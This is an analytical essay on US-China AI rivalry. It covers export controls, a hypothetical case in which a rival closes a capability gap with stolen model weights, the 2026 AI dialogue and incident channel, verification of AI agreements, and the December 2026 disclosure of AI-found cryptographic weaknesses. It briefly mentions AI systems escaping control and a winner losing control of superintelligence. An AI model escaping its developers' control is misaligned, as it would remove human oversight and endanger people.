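A government can announce export restrictions in a day, but lifting them may not restore the old trade, because the rival adapts. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese commentators expected more American controls and broadly agreed that these would push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that China had ordered few of the best Nvidia chips it can buy under licence because it is building its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thinks that industry is probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls do give America time, which is useful against an expansionist rival.

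Responses made before the cause is known may also raise the risk of war. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising, a game in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played out a race for artificial general intelligence. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The ruling reflects what the moderator found plausible, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing would do.

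Speeding up A's own research and sabotaging B's are the hardest steps to avoid once both sides expect them. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the rivalry between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. In the model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two sides end up sabotaging each other. Adding the prospect of a "wonder weapon" or a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse, and so does repeating the game, even though repetition helps cooperation in many such games. The result depends on the payoffs that the modeller chose, so it does not apply to a government that thinks sabotage would lead to nuclear war.

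### Mazarr's alternative to threats

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, responds to the proposal that rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage. Mazarr doubts the threat because neither rival could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks the proposal reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when peace rested on each side knowing that a first strike would not prevent retaliation. A standing threat to strike first undermines that.

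He calls his own strategy Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would show restraint in using new AI capabilities against others.
- The United States would learn as much as it could about AI progress in China and elsewhere, including signs of misuse or of systems escaping control.
- It would keep investing so as not to fall decisively behind.
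- It would make its society and its AI industry hard to cripple, which Mazarr considers the most important part.

Mazarr does not expect promises alone to be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. He treats them as a base for further measures, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

His strategy depends on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others. Many gains would also take years to matter, because people have to test the discoveries and manufacture the goods. No single moment would then give one country lasting dominance, so no rival would need to strike before it. He concedes that leaders might believe otherwise, and that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, but he expects the gradual pace to be obvious enough to calm them.

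That last expectation seems optimistic. The gap between A and B shrank by eight months over a three-month period, and B's leaders could not have calmed anybody in A by pointing out that AI in general advances in small steps. But Mazarr's forecast does give A's cabinet reason to ask what B can now do that A could not already do. If the answer is very little, the danger may have changed only modestly, even if the change in the gap is frightening.

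Parts of the strategy also conflict with each other. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing some of the AI industry to protect it from a first strike. But hidden data centres are what A's officials fear B has built, and they would make it harder for either side to gather the intelligence the strategy needs. "Staying even" has a similar problem when each country measures the gap differently and both want a margin for error.

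### The US-China AI talks of 2026

Asking a rival for an explanation is easier if there is already somebody to ask. Washington and Beijing spent much of 2026 setting up such a channel, and each published its own account of what they had agreed. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) after Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, and Xinhua published *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) two days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. AsiaOne reports Bessent's version of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xinhua's Russian-language *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

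| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | The countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI, and should work together on its development and governance |
| September, Washington | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", meeting next "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", meeting next "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
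| November, Shenzhen | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and no major operation should begin without one | The two countries should step up contacts, prevent AI risks and keep AI always under human control |

The governments use similar words for different things. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, concluded from the May accounts that Washington was promoting a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine. The September texts match almost word for word except in their name for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout.

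The November accounts differ more. Bessent described an agreement about military decisions, while in Xinhua's text Xi made an appeal about AI in general. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same gathering, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and that week his Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

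Even the purpose of the talks took time to settle. According to Quartz (2026), Bessent said in May that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while China wanted technical discussions and in July was still deciding which officials to send. By 10 November, Bessent had added a purpose much closer to A's problem. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying in a speech that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

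### Would an unexplained jump count as an incident?

The U.S.-China incident channel, as officials have described it so far, probably would not cover a sudden capability jump. The September statements do not define an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear which events would justify using the channel or what notice each side would owe. In EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent describes each side promptly warning the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Such warnings suit cases where a model escapes control or breaks into a foreign computer. Chinese scholars have asked for incident channels for a similar reason. One scholar quoted by AI Safety in China warns that others could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

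A capability jump is different because nothing has gone wrong with B's model. A is surprised because B's progress differs from a forecast that only A has seen. B would have no reason to send a warning and may not know that A is alarmed. If A's search found that its weights had been stolen, A would have a better claim than B to use the channel, since the theft is a serious incident involving A's own model.

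Capability jumps are also part of the competition that both governments want to keep out of the talks. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with a short list of narrow technical risks and discussing export controls separately. This is sensible advice for getting talks started, but a question about how B caught up concerns competition, and B's officials could refuse it on those grounds.

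The governments also have not announced who would decide. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In the previous round of AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led for Washington and treated the talks as a national security matter, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders who lack agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds will get "a channel rather than a process". If A's treasury calls B's foreign ministry about the jump, the person who answers may not know about the theft.

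### What older agreements offer

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two countries signed in 1998 to prevent accidents between their ships and aircraft. They think such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Under their proposal, the two countries would agree on definitions of AI incidents, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review each incident afterwards. Working groups would include people from industry, which matters because companies hold most of the evidence.

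The maritime agreement also has a weakness that an AI channel could share. China suspended its meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. A channel that closes when relations worsen is of little use to a government that has just been alarmed. Also, two navies that nearly collide agree that something happened, whereas in A's case only one government has noticed anything.

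A closer precedent for that problem is the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each government had to tell the other at once if its missile-warning system detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of war, so the government that could not explain what it saw had to report it. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either could ask the other for information. A similar clause for AI would let A ask about the jump without calling it an incident or accusing anyone.

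### What an answer is worth

B can deny a secret programme whether or not it has one. Suppose B would always deny having a crash programme if it had none, and would deny it nine times in ten if it had one. A denial would then lower A's belief that B is expansionist only from 43 per cent to 42. If B would lie about a programme only half the time, because its leaders expected A to find out, the same denial would lower the figure to 38. How much a denial should reassure A therefore depends on what A could check afterwards and on what B would lose if A caught it lying.

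Asking B can help even if B lies about the theft. B still learns that A is searching for data centres that do not exist, so when A next does something hostile, B's leaders will know one likely reason. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's spiral model, such knowledge lets two peaceful states recover from a misreading. The risk is that B also learns that A has not discovered the theft, and B's agents may use the time to hide the evidence or steal more. A should therefore finish searching its own laboratories before it asks.

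## What the side that jumped can disclose

B's leaders know how their laboratories caught up. They may learn from a question, or from new export restrictions, that A's officials suspect a hidden crash programme. They then have to decide how much to disclose, and almost every fact that would reassure A's officials would also help A's spies or laboratories.

### What B could reveal and at what price

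It is easiest to start with a B that has done nothing wrong and whose engineers simply found a better algorithm.

| Disclosure | Wrong explanation it helps to rule out | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| How B made the gain | A hidden crash programme, or theft | The method, which A's laboratories could copy |
| How much computing power B used | Hidden data centres | How efficient B's methods are, and where sabotage would hurt |
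| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | That B built the model as a weapon | Which attacks B could make, and which it could not |
| That stronger unreleased models exist | That a later release is a sudden advance | B's real position, and what is worth stealing |
| Notice of coming releases | That B hid a model in order to surprise A | Commercial plans, and time for A to react |

Explaining what caused the gain is the most useful disclosure B could make, and the one that could hurt B most. If B's engineers publish the algorithm, other laboratories can check the explanation by repeating the result within months. But if A's laboratories own more chips, the algorithm may help them more than it helped B, opening a new gap in A's favor. An outline without the details would protect B's position, but A's officials could not check it.

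Figures for computing power have a different weakness. B can list every data centre it used, and A can check the list against satellite photographs and chip sales, but A worries about sites that are not on the list.

Disclosing test results would reassure A if the model did badly at hacking, since such a model would make a poor secret weapon, but high scores would alarm A even if they were reported honestly. Anthropic described in detail what Claude Mythos could do, and Chinese officials feared those abilities.

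Announcing unreleased models can prevent the false alarm that a delayed release causes. If B announced every few weeks how its best unreleased model scored on a test that A trusted, A's estimate of the gap would not change abruptly when B finally released a model. A would also learn B's real position, which probably does B little harm if it trails. But if B had secretly pulled far ahead, the announcements would give A a reason to act before it was too late.

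The side that jumped gives up least by giving notice of its releases. Sir Edward Grey proposed the naval equivalent in 1909, an exchange of shipbuilding figures between Britain and Germany, but the proposal failed. Notice has to become a habit before it helps, because a government that starts giving it after a surprise is too late to help with that one.

A's officials would also have to believe what B told them. In the earlier figures, denying a crash programme without evidence lowered their suspicion by only one percentage point. Disclosures are more useful if A can check them, but checking has drawbacks.

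### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often gain by agreeing to limit them, but they seldom do. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) summarises an explanation that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman gave in a 2020 article. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is keeping it, but that much monitoring can also reveal things that endanger the side being inspected. For example, an inspector who comes to confirm that an army lacks one kind of weapon may see which kinds it has. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

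A simplified calculation shows when a deal exists. Suppose A and B agree not to run secret AI projects. B would gain 6 by cheating unnoticed and lose 4 if inspectors caught it, which they would do with probability m. B then keeps the agreement if

4m ≥ 6 × (1 − m)

which is true when m is at least 0.6. A will not sign for anything less.

B has to decide whether it can accept that much inspection. Suppose B would lose 12 in an arms race, and inspections thorough enough to catch everything would expose secrets worth 10, with less thorough inspections exposing proportionately less. At the required level of 0.6, B would lose 6 from inspections, so it signs. If complete inspections would expose secrets worth 25, B would lose 15 at the same level, so it prefers the arms race. B would then accept a level of at most 12 ÷ 25, or 0.48, so no level of inspection satisfies both governments. Since inspections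 go both ways, A has to make the same calculation, and either government may reject the deal.

A heavier penalty can save the deal. If B would lose 9 by being caught, A needs only 0.4, which B will accept. A more expensive arms race also helps, because B would accept the original 0.6 if the race cost 15 or more. The remaining option is to limit what inspectors learn beyond whether B is complying.

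Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, have argued that the severity of the trade-off depends on two features of the technology. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, because inspectors need to see more when the two are hard to tell apart. The second is how far the technology is integrated into the country's armed forces and economy, because inspecting a widely used technology exposes more secrets. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses of a general-purpose model are nearly indistinguishable and both soldiers and companies will use such models widely.

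### Whether superintelligence is an easier case

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about an agreement not to develop superintelligence. They accept, for the sake of argument, race advocates' belief that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. But they argue that a race would still be disastrous, even for the likely winner. Rivals might attack before the project was finished, the winner might lose control of the system, and the few people who did control it could overwhelm their own country's democratic institutions.

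If both governments understand these dangers, each would rather that neither built superintelligence, and each would build it only if it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with a payoff of 10 to each side if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. Their argument requires that a state which races alone gets 2 and a state which holds back alone gets 0, though their printed table has these two the wrong way round. If q is the chance that the rival is holding back, restraint pays when

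10q > 2q + (1 − q)

which is true once q exceeds one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, q would have to exceed one half. The worse the race looks, the less certain each side needs to be of the other, so monitoring could be far from perfect and still do its job.

Another of their examples shows how disclosure could change a decision. A government expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build one if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If the rival could show convincingly that the chance that it would build one was only 5 per cent, the government would stop.

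They also expect monitoring to expose few secrets. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can already see. States could keep the computers that train new models away from those that run models for their armed forces, so that inspectors of one would not see the other.

The weakest part of the argument is the payoff for racing alone. A government confident it could control superintelligence would value winning at far more than 2, perhaps more than 10. In that case it would race even if it were sure its rival was holding back. RAND models the same rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, using assumptions closer to that, but neither set of numbers comes from measurement.

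Inspecting data centres would also reveal less than the argument requires. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. They also warn that a rival could steal model weights and close the gap at minimal cost. B did this, so inspectors would have correctly found that it had built no large data centre, and A would have been no closer to explaining the jump. The jump also came from an ordinary general-purpose model, the kind of AI for which they think agreements are unlikely.

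### Showing less while proving more

The most familiar way to check a rival is to visit its sites. Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips and compare the electricity bills with the declared use without seeing a model. They would learn how much computing power was there, but not what it was for. They would also learn the layout of a building that their own government might want to sabotage. The published American and Chinese accounts of the two countries' 2026 talks describe a dialogue and an incident channel, but no provision for inspections. For now, governments mostly rely on satellites and trade records.

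A more precise method is to disclose a few chosen facts and use the chips to verify them. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports for the British research agency ARIA, describes AI chips with an extra processor that lets others verify claims about how the owner has used the chip and will use it. B could then prove, for instance, that it had not used its chips for any training run above a certain size, without revealing anything else about its work. B would therefore lose much less by being open.

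In April 2025 this was a proposal. Aarne and Petrie wrote that existing security features on chips would probably not be safe enough, because their makers had designed them in a hurry, for commercial customers and with less capable attackers in mind. They added that governments would worry about hidden back doors, and mentioned suspicions that the NSA, the American agency that makes and breaks codes, had deliberately weakened two US encryption standards. They suggested that rival blocs design the processor together, or that each bloc supply its own and the chip lock itself whenever the two processors disagree.

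Governments would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest dismantling and testing one finished device in a thousand, which would give a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one tampered device in a batch of 1,000 tampered ones (1 − 0.999^1000). That would deter a state that needed thousands of dishonest chips for a secret training run. It would do little against a thief, who might need only one tampered device to smuggle a powerful model out of the system, because the test would have a one in a thousand chance of finding that device. Older chips without the processor would need a separate register. Even if governments agreed on all this, it would help only with later jumps, since B cannot use a processor installed now to prove what it did last spring.

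Third-party evaluation is much closer to practical use. In 2026 the British and American institutes tested Chinese models within days or weeks of release, and their results for Kimi K3 corrected some of the initial alarm. But both institutes belong to governments on one side of the rivalry, and they mostly tested Chinese models that were already public. A tester acceptable to both A and B would need access to unreleased models and could publish little beyond a few agreed scores.

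Such scores have also become harder to interpret. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) points out that models can now do many tasks that are otherwise beyond them if they have enough computing power to reason for longer. A low score for hacking may therefore only show that the evaluator stopped too soon. The evaluator would have to report how much computing power it allowed for each attempt, and A would still wonder what B could do with a hundred times as much.

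### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In December 2026 two American companies and their government had to make these choices about a real discovery. Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve fast enough to be useful. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so the American standards agency NIST has approved "post-quantum" methods that use different mathematics. Governments were already planning to move to these methods over several years.

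Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the American government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard of the discovery from the United States through classified channels.

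On 2 December, the NSA and two other American agencies told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA sent a separate notice to operators of sensitive government networks. Segal, in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, quotes it as describing a "significant threat" once the existing worry about quantum computers was included. Eight technology companies endorsed the government's advice. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the statement of 5 December was partly an attempt to clear up the confusion.

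The companies disclosed that the weaknesses were mathematical, had always existed and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

| What the companies and the government did | Reassuring reading | Reading it leaves open to a foreign government |
|---|---|---|
| Told the American government first | Defenders had time to prepare | The NSA could use the flaws before anyone else knew of them |
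| Announced that the flaws exist | A government planning to exploit them would have kept quiet | It kept quiet until it had what it wanted |
| Named no algorithm | Criminals do not know where to look | Washington knows which foreign systems are open, and their owners do not |
| Withheld the dates | The dates might help others repeat the work | American agencies may have been reading foreign messages for months |
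| Admitted to having unreleased models | Outsiders now know that public models are not the limit | The unreleased models may have other abilities that nobody has mentioned |
| Urged everyone to adopt the new standards | The remedy protects rivals too | The standards are American, and may have flaws of their own |

The announcement is fairly good evidence against a plan to exploit the flaws for long, because once a system changes its encryption, the NSA can no longer use them to read it. The most damaging omission is the dates. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how long American agencies knew about the flaws, and messages those agencies had already recorded would stay readable after the change. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA had found the same weaknesses earlier by itself, and concludes that only people with access to classified information can answer.

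Withholding the names protected less than the companies probably hoped, because foreign codebreakers could infer from public information which methods might be affected. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA's guidance told network operators which encryption methods to find and remove. Operators needed that list, but anyone could read it. Soghoian describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from it that an ordinary computer might be able to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, one of the most common forms of encryption on the web. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and the older RSA method were affected.

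A day after the joint statement, *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the more worrying detail in its title from an Axios report. A foreign government that had just read that there was no immediate threat would now wonder how much more computing power was needed and who had it.

### How other governments and the Chinese press reacted

Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the British centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and that there was no immediate threat. He referred questions about who had made it and why the details were secret to the NSA. Britain kept its timetable for changing the most important systems by the end of 2030. The prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the danger was serious but not imminent, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose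 encryption threat* (2026). Claessens's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (2026) reports that the European Commission shared the American concern and that German authorities did not rule out shorter deadlines.

These are allies, and at least Britain had a classified briefing. Chinese coverage shows how readers without one could interpret the same words. Xinhua reported the joint statement plainly, including what the companies were withholding, and added no comment from Chinese officials. In the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, 胡 (2026), *今日视点丨针对近期AI进展对加密技术的可能影响，美政企两界密集发声*, noted that the American agencies had used the plurals "companies" and "discoveries". Under a heading that translates roughly as "hidden meaning in the American statements", the article concluded that American firms had made further breakthroughs, probably more threatening than the theoretical work on post-quantum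 methods that Anthropic had published on 30 November.

That inference was sound, and Anthropic and OpenAI had confirmed much of it two days before the article appeared. The article did not accuse Washington of planning to use the flaws. It also reported the Israeli cryptographer Yehuda Lindell's opinion that the wording did not suggest a weakness anyone could exploit today. One newspaper article is poor evidence of what Chinese intelligence officials think, but it does show a reader filling in what the Americans had left out, in this case by guessing that there was something bigger behind it.

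Chinese companies and researchers were also making disclosures. The technology outlet 智东西's *OpenAI与Anthropic发现密码体系缺陷 呼吁后量子密码迁移* (2026) reports that MiniMax's newest internal model had found unknown flaws in cipher designs and turned several theoretical attacks into ones that take seconds or minutes. An American analyst would have the same questions about MiniMax that Beijing might have about Anthropic.

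Some researchers could safely disclose much more. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report in which academics in Finland and China listed 63 weaknesses that Chinese AI models had helped to find, 25 of them critical. The weaknesses were in proposals for new Chinese encryption standards, which China had published so that researchers everywhere could test them. Nobody relied on these designs yet, so publishing the flaws put no one at risk. The American companies had found weaknesses in systems already in use, and disclosing them fully would have helped attackers exploit them before the owners could change their encryption.

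### When the true explanation is a confession

B cannot make most of the disclosures in the first table because its agents stole the weights. Its leaders cannot explain the gain without admitting to a theft from the government they want to calm. They could honestly publish how much computing power they used, which would be evidence against hidden data centres. But A's officials would then ask how laboratories with so few chips had done it, and might suspect theft for the first time. Using B's chips to prove that it had carried out no large training run would raise the same question, and a third party that tested the model closely might recognise it as A's.

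B could instead falsely claim to have found a better algorithm. A's laboratories would ask for details and fail to repeat the result. A would then doubt the true things B said as well, just as the Admiralty doubted true statements by Tirpitz.

B's leaders will therefore probably say nothing. Suppose A's officials believe that B would always explain a jump that came from a better algorithm, so they take its silence to rule out that cause. Officials who have considered only a crash programme and a better algorithm start with a 52 per cent belief that B is expansionist. Silence leaves them with only the crash programme, and their belief rises to 63 per cent. Officials who have also considered theft go only from 43 to 46 per cent, because B would keep quiet about theft too.

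If only A's view of its intent mattered, B would do better to confess. Proof of theft would bring A's belief back to 30 per cent, if both kinds of state are equally likely to steal. But B could expect sanctions and the loss of its agents in A, and its leaders may not know that A suspects them of anything worse than theft. They could easily take A's alarm as a sign that A has already discovered the theft, and so see no reason to confess. A's officials would then go on looking for the data centres.

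## Reassurance a rival has reason to believe

Even after a full confession, A's officials would know how B caught up but not what B's leaders mean to do with the model. If the leaders promised never to use it against A, A would still put the probability that B is expansionist at 43 per cent. A government planning an attack would make the same promise, because it would lose nothing by doing so.

The understanding on military AI from the Shenzhen meeting has the same weakness, since either government can promise to keep humans involved whether or not it means it.

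### Why the cost has to differ

A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. It need not hurt an honest state, as long as any loss is small enough to bear. Suppose state B wants to reassure its rival, state A. If B seeks only security, A's trust is worth 6 to it, because A would lift its chip restrictions and slow its own military work. If B is expansionist, A's trust is worth 10, because B would get the same relief and could also take advantage of a rival that had relaxed. An act therefore works as a costly signal if an expansionist B would lose more than 10 by it and a security-seeking B would lose less than 6.

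| What B does | Net gain to a security-seeking B | Net gain to an expansionist B | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a promise | 6 | 10 | Both |
| Burns 4 in money | 2 | 6 | Both |
| Burns 8 in money | −2 | 2 | Only an expansionist B |
| Burns 12 in money | −6 | −2 | Neither |
| Accepts an inspection that costs a security-seeking B 2 and an expansionist B 12 | 4 | −2 | Only a security-seeking B |

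B cannot reassure its rival by spending money, whatever the sum. Trust is worth more to a state that intends to abuse it, so an expansionist B will match anything a security-seeking B is willing to spend. Burning 8 backfires because it deters only the security-seeking B. The inspection works because a security-seeking B loses a few commercial secrets, while a B that is planning an attack loses the surprise.

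Real inspections are less clear-cut. Suppose a security-seeking B would accept an inspection 80 per cent of the time, while an expansionist B, hoping to hide the evidence, would accept 10 per cent of the time. If B accepted, A's belief that B is expansionist would fall from 43 to 9 per cent. If B refused, it would rise to 77 per cent.

This doesn't work for B, because inspectors might discover the stolen weights. If B then lost another 5 through sanctions and lost agents, its total losses would be 7 in exchange for trust worth 6, so even a security-seeking B would refuse, as would the other kind. Officials who hadn't allowed for a guilty secret would raise their estimate to 77 per cent, although the refusal was not evidence of B's aims.

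### Kydd's theory of reassurance

Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) works out when states can send signals like the inspection. Its central result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Under Kydd's assumptions they are, because both kinds of state lose equally if betrayed, but only an untrustworthy state gains by betraying and so gives something up when it cooperates.

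Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned his model into a two-round game that people could play for money. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs in the final round were as follows.

| | Security-seeking player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| You defect and the other cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
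| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| You cooperate and the other defects | $0 | $0 |

The opening round pays the same amounts multiplied by a number α, which sets the stakes. Let t stand for trust, the chance that the other player is security-seeking. If there were only one round, a security-seeker should cooperate when t is at least one half. An opening round allows cooperation to start with less trust than that, provided the stakes are right:

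- A hostile player who cooperates in the opening round for show loses α/3 by doing so, whatever the other player does. Being trusted afterwards is worth 2t/3 on average, because a security-seeking opponent will then cooperate and can be betrayed. Pretending doesn't pay if α ≥ 2t.
- A security-seeker who cooperates in the opening round loses α/3 against a hostile player and gains α/3 against another security-seeker. Being trusted afterwards is worth a further 2t/3. The risk is worth taking if α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t.

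If t is one third, both conditions hold when α is between about 0.67 and 2, and cooperation in the opening round then identifies a security-seeker. If t is one tenth, α has to be between 0.2 and 0.25. As trust falls, the step has to get smaller and the range of sizes that work becomes very narrow, but some step always works. Kydd concluded in a 2005 book that genuine security-seekers could reassure each other however mistrustful they were at first.

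A and B might start by notifying each other of coming model releases, and leave limits on military models until later. A joint statement would be too small a first step, because a hostile B would sign it too. Opening every laboratory to the other side's inspectors would probably be too large a step, because a frightened A would refuse.

### How well it worked in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, for 18 sessions at Purdue University. The computer paired players at random, privately told each player their own type, and told both the probability that the other was security-seeking, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The stakes in the opening round ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those of the final round. Between rounds, players guessed the other's type, earning $0.50 if correct, and stated how confident they were. The sessions produced 8,046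 observations.

The results followed the pattern Kydd had predicted. Security-seeking pairs cooperated most often in the final round when the opening stakes were intermediate. Among players who cooperated in the opening round, fewer than 60 per cent were security-seekers at the lowest stakes. The share rose to nearly 85 per cent at the highest stakes, but few players dared to cooperate at that level.

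The model predicts that two security-seekers will always cooperate in the final round in 14 of the 18 combinations of odds and stakes. Yoder and Haynes saw far less cooperation. Across all levels of trust, the best rate was just over 40 per cent, and even in the most favourable combination it was 54 per cent. When initial trust was low, security-seeking pairs ended in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time at the intermediate stakes that should have suited them. These results count against Kydd's claim that initial mistrust doesn't matter.

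Much of the shortfall seems to come from pessimism. When cooperating in the opening round would have paid better, given how other players actually behaved, security-seekers still defected 43.4 per cent of the time. In one high-trust combination, cooperating was worth $0.91 on average and defecting $0.65. These needless defectors also learned less. After seeing the other player cooperate, they raised their trust by 0.19, compared with 0.25 among those who had cooperated, and they guessed the other player's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent. The remaining players behaved much as Kydd expected, so worst-case thinking looks like a trait of some people rather than something rivalry forces on everyone.

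The experimenters set the odds in Kydd's favour and told players the exact probabilities, which no government knows. That makes the poor results more worrying. But the players could not talk to each other, and officials may reason more carefully than students. If the results do carry over, A's cabinet will be hardest to reassure just after the jump, when its trust is lowest.

### Words and conduct

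Promises may still have some use alongside costly acts. Powers and Strange (2023), in *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, surveyed 813 people at American foreign policy think tanks and advocacy groups, and 551 members of the public. Participants read about an undemocratic country that would be much stronger in 25 years. Some read that its foreign aid followed international good practice, and others that it mainly helped local elites. They also read that the country's leaders had said they were either satisfied or dissatisfied with the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

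Among the policy staff, 56 per cent considered the country a threat to American security if its conduct was bad, and 30 per cent if it was good. Reassuring speeches lowered the share who saw a threat by another 15 points when the conduct was good, but made no difference when it was bad. Good conduct also made the staff 24 points more willing to give the country more influence in international institutions, while speeches had no detectable effect on that.

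The study was about foreign aid, and opinions about an invented country's aid budget may shift more easily than opinions about a real rival's AI. But it suggests that B should state its peaceful aims only after some conduct that fits them. Denials issued while B's agents are still inside A's laboratories will not reassure A if it finds out about the agents.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage from AI to destroy their independence. They call destroying a rival's independence in this way "trampling", and a policy of not doing so "restraint". Their advice fits A's position in January, when A was nine months ahead and B was afraid of it, better than it fits B's position now. They leave open how countries other than the United States could adapt it.

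The paper borrows a classification of costly signals from Kai Quek, who also worked on the perspective-taking experiments. The AI examples in the table are partly theirs.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example with AI | Would it hold back an aggressive state that had become dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public vow to use advanced AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty | Yes, if breaking the vow costs more than dominating would gain |
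| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Paying for a safety laboratory that rivals may use | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Funding a permanent staff to check military models against published rules | No |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Putting chips in a third country that can seize them | Yes, if losing the chips costs more than dominating would gain |

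Sunk and instalment costs are versions of burning money. They can only convey information, because a state that has already paid, or will have to pay anyway, has no less reason to dominate. Patell and Guest show why such payments don't help a rival tell a restrained state from an aggressive one. Let c be what a preventive war would cost each side, and V what an aggressive state would gain from domination. A restrained state would pay up to c to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to V + c, since avoiding the war also preserves its chance to dominate. If c is 10 and V is 30, the restrained state would pay at most 10 and the aggressive one at most 40, so the aggressive state would match any payment the restrained one was willing to make.

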